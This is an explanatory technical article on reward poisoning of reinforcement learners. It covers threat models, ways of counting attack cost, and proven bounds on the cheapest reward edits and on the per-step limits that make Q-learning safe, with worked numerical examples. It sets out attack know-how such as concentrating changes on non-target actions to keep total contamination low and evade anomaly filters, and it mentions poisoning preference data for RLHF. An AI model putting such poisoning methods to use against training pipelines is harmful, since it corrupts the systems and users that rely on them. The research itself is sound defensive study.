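# Reward poisoning of reinforcement learners: which target policies can be installed, and at what cost

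## What is reward poisoning, and how is its cost counted?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters only those rewards during training, not the learner's code, so that the learner adopts behaviour the attacker has chosen.

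Many systems are vulnerable to reward poisoning because their rewards come from people. Recommender systems infer rewards from clicks, purchases and viewing time, and a chatbot may infer them from the mood of a user's reply. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users deliberately taught misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. Reward poisoning also has a benign precursor, policy teaching, in which a principal adds incentives to an agent's rewards to influence what it does. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, trace that work back to 2008.

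### The learner and its environment

The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner observes the current state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π specifies an action for every state. Zhang and colleagues' running example is a chain of five states with two actions, left and right. Every move carries a penalty of 0.1, and the goal at the right end is worth 1. A learner that chooses left at the left end stays put. The best policy is to move right.

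Some tasks run in episodes of a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and then reset. Others never end, so a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The state value V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the learner follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total if the learner first takes action a in state s and then follows π. An asterisk marks the best policy, π*, and its values.

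Suppose the goal in the chain is four moves from the left end, the last move gives a reward of 1, every other move gives −0.1, and γ is 0.9. Walking right from the left end then has a discounted return of −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458. Bumping the wall once before walking right has a return of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458, or about 0.312.

The attacker in this example wants the learner to bump the wall whenever it stands at the left end, and has no preference elsewhere. The rule the attacker wants the learner to follow is the target policy, π†. The suboptimality gap g is the true long-run reward lost by taking the target action instead of the best one, at the state where the loss is greatest:

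g = max over s of [Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, π†(s))].

In the chain, g is 0.458 − 0.312, or about 0.146. This gap measures the loss from a single deviation followed by good play. A learner that bumped the wall forever would collect −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, so it would lose 1.458, ten times as much.

A learner has to estimate these values. Q-learning, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues attack, keeps its estimates in a table. After each step, it moves the entry for the current state and chosen action part of the way towards r + γ max Q, where the maximum is over the actions in the next state. A false reward enters the table through r, and its effect later spreads through the second term to states that lead to the one where it was given.

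To fill in its estimates, a learner has to try actions that look poor. An ε-greedy learner picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. An optimistic learner adds a bonus to each action's estimate, which shrinks as the action is tried more often. The standard example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies this rule in bandits, which are decision problems with one state. The paper's bonus at round t, for an action tried N times, is 3σ√(log t / N), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. At round 10,000 with σ = 0.1, the bonus is 0.29 for an action tried ten times and 0.03 for one tried a thousand times.

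Regret is the total expected reward of the best policy over T episodes or steps, minus that of the learner's own policies. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T), so its average regret per episode or step tends to zero. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an optimistic algorithm, UCBMQ, whose regret grows like √T. Ignoring constants, that is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. An ε-greedy learner with a fixed ε is not a no-regret learner. Its regret contains a term εT because, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, it keeps sampling every action, including those it could have ruled out early.

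### An attacker in the middle

In the standard threat model, the attacker sits between the environment and the learner. The environment produces a reward r, the attacker passes on r + δ, and the learner updates on the sum as if it were the true reward. Jun and colleagues see an opportunity for this attack in industrial systems that choose actions, collect rewards and update policies in separate modules, because an attacker between the modules can see both the action and its reward. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the example of training on an untrusted simulator.

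*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists several things an attacker might corrupt, including rewards, the learner's actions, the transition probabilities and stored datasets. These are all training-time attacks, which change the policy itself. A test-time attack feeds misleading observations to a finished policy without changing it.

A white-box attacker knows the environment, and in some papers also the learner's algorithm and current estimates, while a black-box attacker has to learn the environment during the attack. Attacks also differ in what δ may depend on. In an adaptive attack, δ depends on the learner's current estimates. In a non-adaptive attack, it depends only on the current state, action and next state, which amounts to replacing the true reward function with a fixed false one. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online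 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use non-adaptive attacks because a learner behaves in a fixed false environment as it would in any fixed environment, so the attacker can predict the outcome without knowing the algorithm.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider the standard model unrealistic. An attacker can't overwrite the ratings that real diners give restaurants, but can register fake accounts and post invented reviews. Their attacker therefore leaves every genuine reward intact and adds false records, each within the normal range of rewards. Being unable to change genuine rewards makes this attacker weaker than the standard one, but it is also stronger in one way, because it can review any restaurant, including one that the system did not recommend that day.

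### What papers count as cost

A per-step bound Δ limits the largest single change, max |δ|. Total contamination is the sum of |δ| over the run. Some papers count the changed rewards, regardless of how much each one changed. Others count off-target steps, where the learner's action differs from the target policy's. For an attacker who adds data, the natural unit is the injected record.

These measures can give very different values for the same attack. Suppose a bandit has an action A that always gives a reward of 1 and an action B that always gives 0.5, and the target is B, so g is 0.5. The learner keeps a running average for each action. It tries A once, then B once, and from then on takes the action with the higher average, apart from rare random trials. Suppose also that over 10,000 steps it takes A 50 times in total, counting the first try and the random trials. The attacker has to keep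 A's average below B's throughout, and can do so in several ways.

| Attack | Largest change | Total contamination | Changed rewards | Injected records | Off-target steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 0.6 each time | 0.6 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Raise B by 0.6 each time | 0.6 | 5,970 | 9,950 | 0 | 50 |
| Lower A and raise B by 0.3 each time | 0.3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Lower A's first reward by 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
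| Add 75 fake records of A paying 0 | 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 50 |

Each of the first three attacks makes B look better than A by 0.1. This is the margin, m, by which the target policy looks better than every alternative under the poisoned rewards. In the fourth attack, A's average after n tries is 1 − 30/n, which is still only 0.4 at the fiftieth try. In the fifth, the fake records arrive right after A's first try, and 50 genuine rewards of 1 and 75 fake zeros again average 0.4. In that row, the first two cost columns give the distance between the fake rewards and A's true mean, which Zeng and colleagues report alongside the number of records.

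Lowering A's rewards and raising B's require the same largest change, but raising B's takes 199 times as much total contamination. Splitting the change between the two actions halves the largest change but takes 100 times as much total contamination as lowering A's rewards alone. One large cut to a single reward adds up to the same total as the fifty small cuts, but it gives the learner a reward of −29 when genuine rewards are 0.5 or 1, so any filter for abnormal values would catch it.

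The last column does not distinguish the attacks. Zhang and colleagues limit the largest change and count the rounds in which the learner's value table ranks another action above the target, which is close to counting off-target steps. A random trial that leaves the ranking intact does not add to their count, so all five attacks would score close to zero. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, report the number of changed rewards and the total contamination separately. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the change in reward at each step to a penalty λ for each off-target step and averages the sum over the run. With λ = 1, the cost per step is 0.008 for lowering A and 0.602 for raising B.

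The same symbol can mean different things in different papers. Xu and colleagues use C for the number of corrupted steps, while *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use it for total contamination.

When the attacker rewrites the reward function once and a planner then computes a policy from it, there is no run to sum over, so cost is measured as the distance between the true reward function and the false one. Banihashem and colleagues use Euclidean distance. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) allows a family of distances that runs from the sum of the changes to the largest single change. Lowering A by 0.6 and raising B by 0.6 cost the same under all of these distances. The two changes differ in cost only when a learner takes one action far more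 often than the other, which is why Rakhsha and colleagues treat the sum over time as the relevant cost against a learner that acts while it learns.

### What papers count as success

Rangi and colleagues require that, under the poisoned rewards, any policy that departs from the target at some state and step must have a strictly lower value at that state and step. This must hold at every state, including those the target policy never reaches. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, and Banihashem and colleagues in their formulation of the attack, require the target action only at states the target policy visits.

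The two standards differ when, for example, a start state has a door on each side and the target policy takes the left one. Under the every-state standard, the attacker must make the target's action look best even inside the right-hand room, which a learner following the target policy never enters. Under the visited-states standard, the attacker may still have to lower the rewards in the right-hand room so that entering it is worse than going left, but the target's action need not look best inside. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that every policy reaches every state.

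Both standards describe the poisoned environment. A learner that is still exploring may never settle on a single policy, so for that case Rakhsha and colleagues define success by the learner's behaviour and require the number of off-target steps to be o(T). Jun and colleagues use the same test for bandits. Zhang and colleagues require that, over an endless run, the expected number of rounds in which the value table disagrees with the target is finite.

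An attack can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a learner's table disagrees with the target, and its action strays from it, √T times in T steps. That is 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million. The share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the attack passes the o(T) test, but it fails the finite test because the count never stops growing. The reverse can happen with an ε-greedy learner that has two actions and ε fixed at 0.1. Its table may agree with the target from some point on while its random trials miss the target at 5 per cent of steps for ever. An attack is usually called feasible if it stays within the stated limits and leaves the learner off target at only a vanishing share of steps, but Zhang and colleagues use the word for attacks that pass their finite test. A proof that no attack can succeed at every state does not settle whether one can succeed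 at the states the target visits.

### Why attackers leave the target action's reward alone

Suppose an attack adds 0.1 to the reward each time the learner takes the target action. If the attack succeeds, the learner takes that action at nearly every step, and each time adds 0.1 to the total cost. Over T on-target steps the cost is 0.1T, which is 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 100,000 after a million. Jun and colleagues simulated a two-action bandit with a gap of 1 for 10,000 rounds and found the same contrast as in the table. The cost was linear in T when the attack raised the target's reward, but only logarithmic in T when it lowered the alternative's reward by 1.2.

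The attacker also can't stop altering rewards once the learner has adopted the target policy. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares attacks with a fixed total budget on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and HalfCheetah. An attack that alters the reward at every step exhausts its budget early. The learner then receives genuine rewards that contradict the false ones, which makes it easier to correct its policy. The effect lasts longer when an attack concentrates its changes on actions far from the target, because the learner then seldom takes those actions and gathers little new evidence about them.

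Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) call this remedy a non-target-only attack in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, the extended version of their earlier paper. Such an attack never changes the reward of an action that the target policy prescribes, so its total contamination is at most the largest change multiplied by the number of off-target steps. A no-regret learner takes only o(T) off-target steps, since under the poisoned rewards each one adds to its regret. Rangi and colleagues impose the same restriction for the same reason. Against a learner that explores at a fixed rate, contamination still grows linearly with T. With ε = 0.1 in the two-action example, the learner picks A at 5 per cent of steps, and if the attacker lowers A's reward by 0.6 each time, the total contamination is 0.03T.

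The restriction also requires larger changes at each step. In the table, an attacker who can alter the rewards of both actions needs changes of only 0.3, while one who can alter only A's needs 0.6. An attacker with a tight per-step limit therefore has reason to alter the target action's reward, while one with a tight limit on the total has reason to leave it alone. In the bounded-reward setting, where poisoned rewards must lie in the same range as genuine ones, the attacker may be unable to lower the other actions' rewards far enough.

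Researchers study whether an attacker can install a given target policy at all when each change is bounded or rewards must stay within their normal range. They also study whether the attacker can do so with total contamination that grows more slowly than T. If this is possible, the environment and target policy are attackable; otherwise they are intrinsically robust, even if the learner has no special defence.

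## How far must the reward function move before the target policy becomes the best one?

In the simplest version of the problem, the attacker edits the reward function once, and the learner then computes exactly the best policy for the edited rewards. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) studied this version as a form of policy teaching in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*. The attacker looks for the smallest edit that makes the target policy the best one. Many non-adaptive attacks on learners that are still exploring rely on the same calculation.

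Rakhsha and colleagues consider tasks that never end and score a policy by its average reward per step, written ρ. They count the edit as successful if the target policy's average reward is higher than every other policy's by at least the margin m.

### Comparing the target with its neighbours

Checking the target against every other policy quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows, because |S| states and |A| actions give |A|^|S| − 1 alternatives. With two actions, there are 31 alternatives for five states and about 10^30 for a hundred.

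Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours. A neighbour takes the same action as the target in every state except one, s, where it takes another action a. The target has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, which is 5 in the small example and 100 in the large one.

If the target policy beats each neighbour by at least m, then taking a different action at any single state and following the target afterwards lowers the expected reward. The difference between the target's average reward and any other policy's is a weighted sum of these single-state losses, so the target is the only best policy.

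The second step extends the full margin m from the target's neighbours to all other policies. Take a policy that differs from the target at three states. Because it is worse than the target, switching to the target's action in at least one of those states raises its average. The policy then differs at two states, and a second such switch leaves it differing at one, which makes it a neighbour. Neither switch lowered the average, so the neighbour is at least as good as the original policy. Since the neighbour trails the target by at least m, the original policy does too.

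### The change needed at each state

For each neighbour, Rakhsha and colleagues define the quantity

χ_m(s, a) = max{0, [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + m] / μ(s)},

where μ(s) is the share of steps that the neighbour spends in state s. The numerator is the neighbour's advantage over the target plus the margin. Lowering the reward for action a at state s by x lowers the neighbour's average by only μ(s)x, since the neighbour collects that reward only when it is in s. Dividing by μ(s) therefore gives the cut that puts the neighbour exactly m behind. If the target is already far enough ahead, χ is zero.

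Suppose the learner is in state Y on one step in ten and in state X on the other nine, whatever it does. Only one action is available in X. In Y, the better action gives a reward of 1 and the target action gives 0.5. The neighbour policy, which takes the better action in Y, receives 0.5 more than the target policy on a tenth of the steps, so its average reward is 0.05 higher. With m = 0.1, χ is (0.05 + 0.1)/0.1 = 1.5. If the learner were always in Y, χ would be (0.5 + 0.1)/1 = 0.6.

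When Y is rare, the margin requires a larger change in reward, because an average lead of 0.1 per step over the whole run has to come from a tenth of the steps. Removing the target's disadvantage is no harder, since that part of χ is 0.5 in both cases.

### Upper and lower bounds on the cost

Rakhsha and colleagues measure cost by a distance of order p: raise each change to the power p, add up the results, and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of the changes, with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance, and as p grows without limit it approaches the largest single change. Writing ‖χ‖p for the same operation applied to all the values of χ, and ‖χ‖∞ for the largest of them, they prove that the cheapest successful edit satisfies

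(α/2) · ‖χ‖∞ ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖p.

The upper bound comes from an attack that subtracts χ_m(s, a) from the reward of every action the target policy does not take and leaves the other rewards alone. The target's average reward does not change. Each neighbour takes just one of the altered actions, so each cut lowers only one neighbour's average, by exactly the amount required. The size of this edit is ‖χ‖p, and Rakhsha and colleagues show that no other non-target-only attack is smaller.

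The lower bound applies to every possible edit. It depends on the coefficient α, which measures how much next-state distributions overlap. The overlap between two state–action pairs is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of reaching that state. The coefficient α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs. It equals 1 if the next state never depends on the current state and action, and 0 if some two pairs can never lead to the same next state.

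Consider the state and action with the largest χ. The attacker has to shift the comparison between that action and the target's action by at least χ. If no single change exceeds d, raising one reward and lowering the other shifts the comparison by at most 2d. The attacker can also alter rewards that the learner will collect later, but these matter to the comparison only to the extent that the two actions lead to different states. The overlap removes at least a share α of the remaining difference at each step, so the total shift is at most

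2d · [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = 2d/α.

Since this must be at least χ, d must be at least αχ/2. The largest single change never exceeds any of the other distances, so the same lower bound holds for all of them.

### One state and two actions

In the restaurant-style bandit of the previous section, action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.5, and the target is B. There is only one state and every action returns to it, so α is 1. The only neighbouring policy always takes A. Its advantage is 0.5 and it spends every step in that state, so with m = 0.1, χ is 0.6. The theorem therefore bounds the cost between 0.3 and 0.6.

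If the attacker wants to minimize the largest single change, the best edit lowers A by 0.3 and raises B by 0.3, which attains the lower end. Lowering A alone by 0.6 attains the upper end. If the attacker instead wants to minimize the sum of the changes, both edits total 0.6, and no edit can total less because the difference between the two rewards has to move by 0.6. Under Euclidean distance, the size of the edit is about 0.42 if the change is split and 0.6 if only A is lowered.

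A third action makes the upper bound loose even for the sum of the changes. Suppose action C has a reward of 0.8. An attacker who doesn't change B's reward has to lower A's by 0.6 and C's by 0.4, a total change of 1.0. Raising B's reward by 0.6 puts it above both. In a one-off edit, the attacker can therefore often make the smallest total change by editing the target action's reward, unlike in an attack on a learner that goes on acting.

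### How later rewards make an edit cheaper

The factor α matters when a choice has lasting consequences. Suppose a learner at a fork chooses between a left room and a right room. It enters the room it chose with probability 0.9 and the other room otherwise. At each step in a room, it returns to the fork with probability 0.1, so a stay lasts ten steps on average. Each step in the left room gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0. The attacker wants the learner to choose the right room.

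A round trip takes eleven steps on average. A learner that chooses left spends nine of them in the left room and collects 9, while one that chooses right collects 1. Choosing left earns 8 more per round trip, and a margin of 0.1 per step adds 1.1. Since the learner is at the fork once per round trip, χ is 9.1. The two rooms overlap only in their 0.1 chance of leading back to the fork, so α is 0.1. The bounds on the largest single change are therefore 0.455 and 9.1.

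The true minimum is close to the lower bound. The attacker lowers the rewards for choosing left and for being in the left room by 0.506, and raises the rewards for choosing right and for being in the right room by the same amount. The two policies differ by eight steps per round trip in each room and by one choice at the fork, so these edits shift the difference in reward between them by 18 × 0.506, or 9.1. An attacker who wants the smallest sum of changes can lower the left room's reward by 1.14 and change nothing else. A non-target-only attacker cannot change the rewards in either room, because the rooms offer no alternative to the action the target prescribes, so it must lower the reward for choosing left by 9.1.

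Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations show a similar gap. Their main environment has four states and two actions, left and right. An action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. They varied one state's reward from −5 to 5 and the margin from 0 to 1, and measured each edit by its largest change to a reward. Every reward edit succeeded, and the change needed grew with the margin. It could be much smaller when edits were unrestricted than when they were limited to non-target actions. The pattern held in a navigation task with nine states.

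The randomness in the four-state environment gives an α of 0.1, so the two bounds on the largest change differ by a factor of twenty. The theorem reliably identifies what makes a target require large reward changes, but in an environment like this one it gives only a rough estimate of their size. In a deterministic environment where two actions lead to different states, α is zero and the lower bound is uninformative.

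### Discounted rewards

Discounting limits how much an attacker can gain by editing later rewards, even if next states never overlap. In the extended version of their paper, Rakhsha and colleagues treat average and discounted reward together. For edits to rewards alone, their lower bound on the cost becomes

[(1 − γ + γα)/2] · ‖χ₀‖∞,

where χ₀ is χ with the margin set to zero. With γ = 1 the factor is α/2, as before. With α = 0 it is (1 − γ)/2, which still gives the attacker a minimum cost in a deterministic environment.

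Under discounting, χ₀ is the value lost by taking the target action at a state instead of the alternative if the learner follows the target policy afterwards, while g is the loss if the learner plays well afterwards. In the five-state chain, where the target is to bump the wall at the left end, χ₀ is 1.458 and g is 0.146 at the leftmost state.

If the margin is negligible, the attacker can make bumping better than moving right at the left end with either of two edits. The first lowers the reward for moving right there by 1.458. The learner makes that move only once, so this single reduction has to make moving right worse than bumping forever. The second raises the reward for bumping by only 0.146, which is enough because the learner collects the increase at every step.

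### Poisoning a stored dataset

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) bounds the cost in terms of g. The learner receives a fixed dataset of T records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies in the data and the reward for each state–action pair by averaging the recorded rewards, then plans as if these estimates were exact. The attacker may change any recorded reward, and must make the target action's value exceed every alternative's by m at every state.

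This margin is a difference in action values, while Rakhsha and colleagues' margin is a difference in average reward, so the same number can be a stricter requirement in one paper than in the other. Write n for the number of records of the least-recorded state–action pair, and g for the gap in the environment that the learner would estimate from clean data. If the target is not already the best policy there, the cheapest edit satisfies

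½(1 − γ)(g + m) · n^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)(g + m) · T^(1/p).

The half appears because the attacker can raise the value of every target action and lower the values of all other actions. Changing each value by (g + m)/2 is enough, and every successful edit changes at least one action value by at least that much. The factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ come from converting changes in action values into changes in rewards. A reward equals the action's value minus γ times the expected value of the next state, so if the largest change in any action value is x, the largest change in any reward lies between (1 − γ)x and (1 + γ)x.

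The learner averages the records for each pair, so shifting the estimated reward of a pair with N records by x requires changing those records by Nx in total. Ma and colleagues show that spreading the change evenly never makes the attack larger than concentrating it would. The size of an even change is Nx under the sum, x√N under Euclidean distance, and x under the largest single change. Collecting more data therefore increases the sum and the Euclidean distance the attack needs, but not the largest single change.

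Take actions A and B again, with a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the dataset has 50 records of A and 9,950 of B.

| Cost measure | Lower bound | Cheapest edit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 1.5 | 30 | 5,700 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.21 | 4.23 | 57 |
| Largest single change | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The edit with the smallest total change lowers the reward in all 50 records of A by 0.6 and leaves B alone, for a total of 30. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, that total would rise to 300, but an attacker who instead minimized the largest change to any single record would still need a change of only 0.3. The attacker keeps the total down by editing the action with fewer records, so a defender would gain far more from extra records of A than from extra records of B.

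The upper bound is far above the true cost because it allows for an edit to every record in the dataset. The lower bound is loose because it assumes the attacker can gain as much as possible from later rewards. With a single state, the attacker can gain nothing from them, since both actions lead to the same future.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, extend the problem to learners trained on people's preferences and measure the cost by the number of preference samples the attacker must supply.

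### What the cheapest edits look like

Ma and colleagues' smallest experiment has two states. In each, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other state gives 0. With γ = 0.9, they calculate that staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The target policy is always to move, the margin is 1, and the dataset has one record for each state and action. Here g + m is 2, so the bounds on the Euclidean cost are 0.1 and 3.8. The lowest-cost edit swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. This changes four rewards by 1 each, for a Euclidean cost of 2.

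For comparison, they also applied reward shaping to the same data, which alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Here it lowers all four rewards by 1. This moves them exactly as far as the attack does, but staying remains the best choice. The distance between two reward functions therefore doesn't show whether they favour different policies. An auditor who found a discrepancy of size 2 would also need to know its direction to tell whether the best policy had changed.

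In a larger task, the learner crosses a grid to reach a goal. The reward is −1 for entering an ordinary cell, −10 for entering a grey cell and 2 for reaching the goal, where the learner then stays and receives nothing more. The target route is shorter than the best one but crosses two grey cells. When Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of the changes, the attack altered only one reward in the dataset, adding 3.27 to the reward for a single action at the goal. The learner can repeat that action forever, so arriving sooner outweighs the two penalties of 10. As at the fork, the attacker gains most by changing a reward that the learner will collect many times.

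When the attack minimised Euclidean distance instead, it spread the edit over many cells, raising rewards along the target route and lowering them along the original one. The edit's size was about 2.64, which Ma and colleagues call small compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. That comparison is weak because, in a task that never ends, adding 100 to every reward would make the edit look far smaller without changing the best policy or the size of the edit needed. The gap plus the margin is a better basis for comparison because it measures the distance the attacker has to cover.

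### When an edit is certain to exist

If the attacker can set the reward of every state–action pair freely, some edit always installs the target policy. For average reward, this follows from Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, because the attacker can always subtract χ. For discounted reward, Ma and colleagues give a construction that ignores the original rewards. The attacker sets the reward to (1 − γ)m for every target action and −γm for every other action. Always following the target policy is then worth m from any state. Taking another action once and then returning to the target policy is worth −γm + γm = 0, so the target action is better by exactly m in every state. With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, the two rewards are 0.1 and −0.9.

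The argument requires that the attacker be able to change any reward independently and by any amount. A cap on each change, or a requirement that rewards stay in their normal range, can rule out the necessary changes. So can shared features that tie the rewards of different states together, as in the environments that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study.

The form of the learner's model can also restrict the attacker. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a controller steers a simulated vehicle and fits its losses as a quadratic function of position, velocity and applied force. The attacker can therefore install only policies that are best under some loss of that form. To redirect the vehicle from the origin to a point one unit away, the version of the attack that minimised the sum of the changes altered only 10 of the 400 recorded rewards.

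An attacker who can change only the transition probabilities may be unable to install the target policy. If all rewards are nearly equal, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than the others by the required margin. In Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state environment, these attacks became infeasible once the margin exceeded 0.85. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) prove in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if the attacker can influence the learner only through a second agent's behaviour, even deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard.

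## How small must each change be for the learner to stay safe?

If the per-step bound Δ is small enough, no attack can install the target policy, even against a learner with no defence. Zhang and colleagues prove three thresholds on Δ for Q-learning. Below Δ1, the learner ends up with the best policy whatever the attacker does. Below Δ2, the attacker cannot make the target policy last. Above Δ3, the attacker can install it with a fixed false reward function. Their attacker sees the learner's whole value table and may alter the reward at every step by up to Δ.

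### How far the estimates can drift

An attacker who keeps changing tactics gives the learner rewards that follow no fixed pattern, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges does not apply, and the value table may never settle. Zhang and colleagues instead bound its values between those of two tables that do settle.

We replay the poisoned run twice, keeping the same starting table and the same sequence of states and actions. Each reward is the true reward plus Δ in the high replay, and the true reward minus Δ in the low replay.

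No entry in the high replay ever falls below the matching entry in the poisoned run. At the start the two are equal. Suppose the claim holds before some step. That step replaces one entry, Q, with

(1 − α)Q + α(reward + γ max Q′),

where α is the step size, the fraction of the way the entry moves, and max Q′ is the highest entry for the next state. The old entry is at least as large in the high replay, by assumption, and so is max Q′. The reward is too, because r + Δ is at least r + δ. If α is at most 1, none of these terms has a negative weight, so the new entry is also at least as large. The same argument in reverse shows that no entry in the low replay ever rises above the poisoned one.

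Both replays are ordinary Q-learning with a fixed reward function, so their tables converge. It doesn't matter that the poisoned learner chose the actions, since Q-learning converges under any way of choosing them that keeps trying every action in every state. Adding Δ to every reward adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), to every action value. So in the long run, apart from an error that shrinks to zero,

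Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q_t(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ),

where Q_t is the poisoned learner's estimate at step t. With γ = 0.9, changes of up to 0.01 per reward can move an estimate by at most 0.1.

The proof needs two conditions. The first is that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/k at an entry's kth update meets this condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares sum to about 1.64. A constant step size doesn't, because its squares also add up to infinity. The infinite sum lets an estimate recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares lets random noise average out.

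The other condition is that the learner visits every state and tries every action there infinitely often. Zhang and colleagues assume that purely random actions would achieve this, and their learner is ε-greedy with a fixed ε, so it never stops taking some random actions. Without this condition, an entry could keep its initial value forever, and the true rewards would never correct it.

### Two guarantees for the defender

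Consider the state where the target action is worst, with a true value g below the best action's. The attacker can raise the target action's estimate by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower the best action's by at most the same amount. If the two shifts together are smaller than g, the best action stays ahead. The attacker therefore fails whenever Δ is below

Δ2 = (1 − γ)g/2.

Applying the same reasoning to every state gives a stronger guarantee. Let h be the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the runner-up. If Δ is below

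Δ1 = (1 − γ)h/2,

no action can overtake the best one anywhere, so the learner eventually follows π*. Between Δ1 and Δ2, the learner is safe from this particular target, but the attacker may still be able to stop it from settling on the best policy.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already found a limit of the same form for fixed edits. They define a "robust region" around the true reward function and show that no false reward function inside it can install the target. The region's radius is 1 − γ times the distance from the true value table to the nearest table that ranks the target first. If distance is measured as the largest change to any entry, that distance is g/2 and the radius is Δ2. Zhang and colleagues' proof extends the limit to attackers who vary their changes from step to step.

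### A guarantee for the attacker

For the upper threshold, Zhang and colleagues start with the value table the attacker wants and work back to the rewards. At each state where the attacker has a preference, they raise the true value of the target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the value of every other action by the same amount. They leave all other states alone. The target action now comes first if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds g, that is, if Δ is above

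Δ3 = (1 + γ)g/2.

Ma and colleagues prove that every value table corresponds to exactly one reward function. As with a stored dataset, each reward changes by at most 1 + γ times the largest shift in any action value. The largest shift here is Δ/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than Δ and the attack stays within the bound.

For the learner, this is an ordinary environment in which the target is the best policy, so Q-learning finds it. Zhang and colleagues' test of feasibility requires the expected number of rounds of disagreement to be finite, which they show using a 2003 result by Even-Dar and Mansour on how fast Q-learning converges. For suitable step sizes, the probability that the Q-table is still far from its limit after t steps falls roughly like e^(−c√t), where c is a constant. These probabilities have a finite sum, though it can be enormous, depending on how the learner explores.

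### The band between the thresholds

Whenever the target excludes the best action at its worst state, Δ2 and Δ3 depend on the same gap g, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

Δ3/Δ2 = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

The ratio between the two thresholds is 3 at γ = 0.5, 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99, so the theorems leave a wide range of Δ undecided for a far-sighted learner. The thresholds are equal only at γ = 0, when the learner ignores the future. Both are then g/2, which matches the familiar attack on two actions in a single state, where the attacker lowers one action's reward and raises the other's, each by half the gap.

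The bounds for a stored dataset have the same two factors. If the margin is zero and the attack is measured by its largest single change, Ma and colleagues' lower and upper bounds become Δ2 and Δ3. Both papers convert between rewards and action values, and this conversion is accurate only to within these factors.

Δ2 is low because it assumes the attacker can push two estimates to opposite extremes at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extreme is attainable on its own. For example, always adding Δ raises every estimate by the full Δ/(1 − γ). But when two actions lead to many of the same later rewards, raising those rewards for one action also raises the estimate for the other. Δ3 is high because its construction keeps the values of all other states unchanged, which the attacker doesn't need to do.

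### The chain, worked through

Zhang and colleagues' published thresholds for the chain, where the target is to bump the wall at the left end, fit a version in which every move, including the last, has a reward of −0.1 and arrival adds 1, so the last move's total reward is 0.9. The earlier calculations with this chain set that reward at 1, which gives slightly larger values. The table below lists the action values by state for γ = 0.9. Its last two columns give the thresholds for an attacker whose only aim is to make the learner choose left in that state.

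| State | Value of moving right | Value of moving left | Gap | Δ2 | Δ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.139 | 0.0069 | 0.132 |
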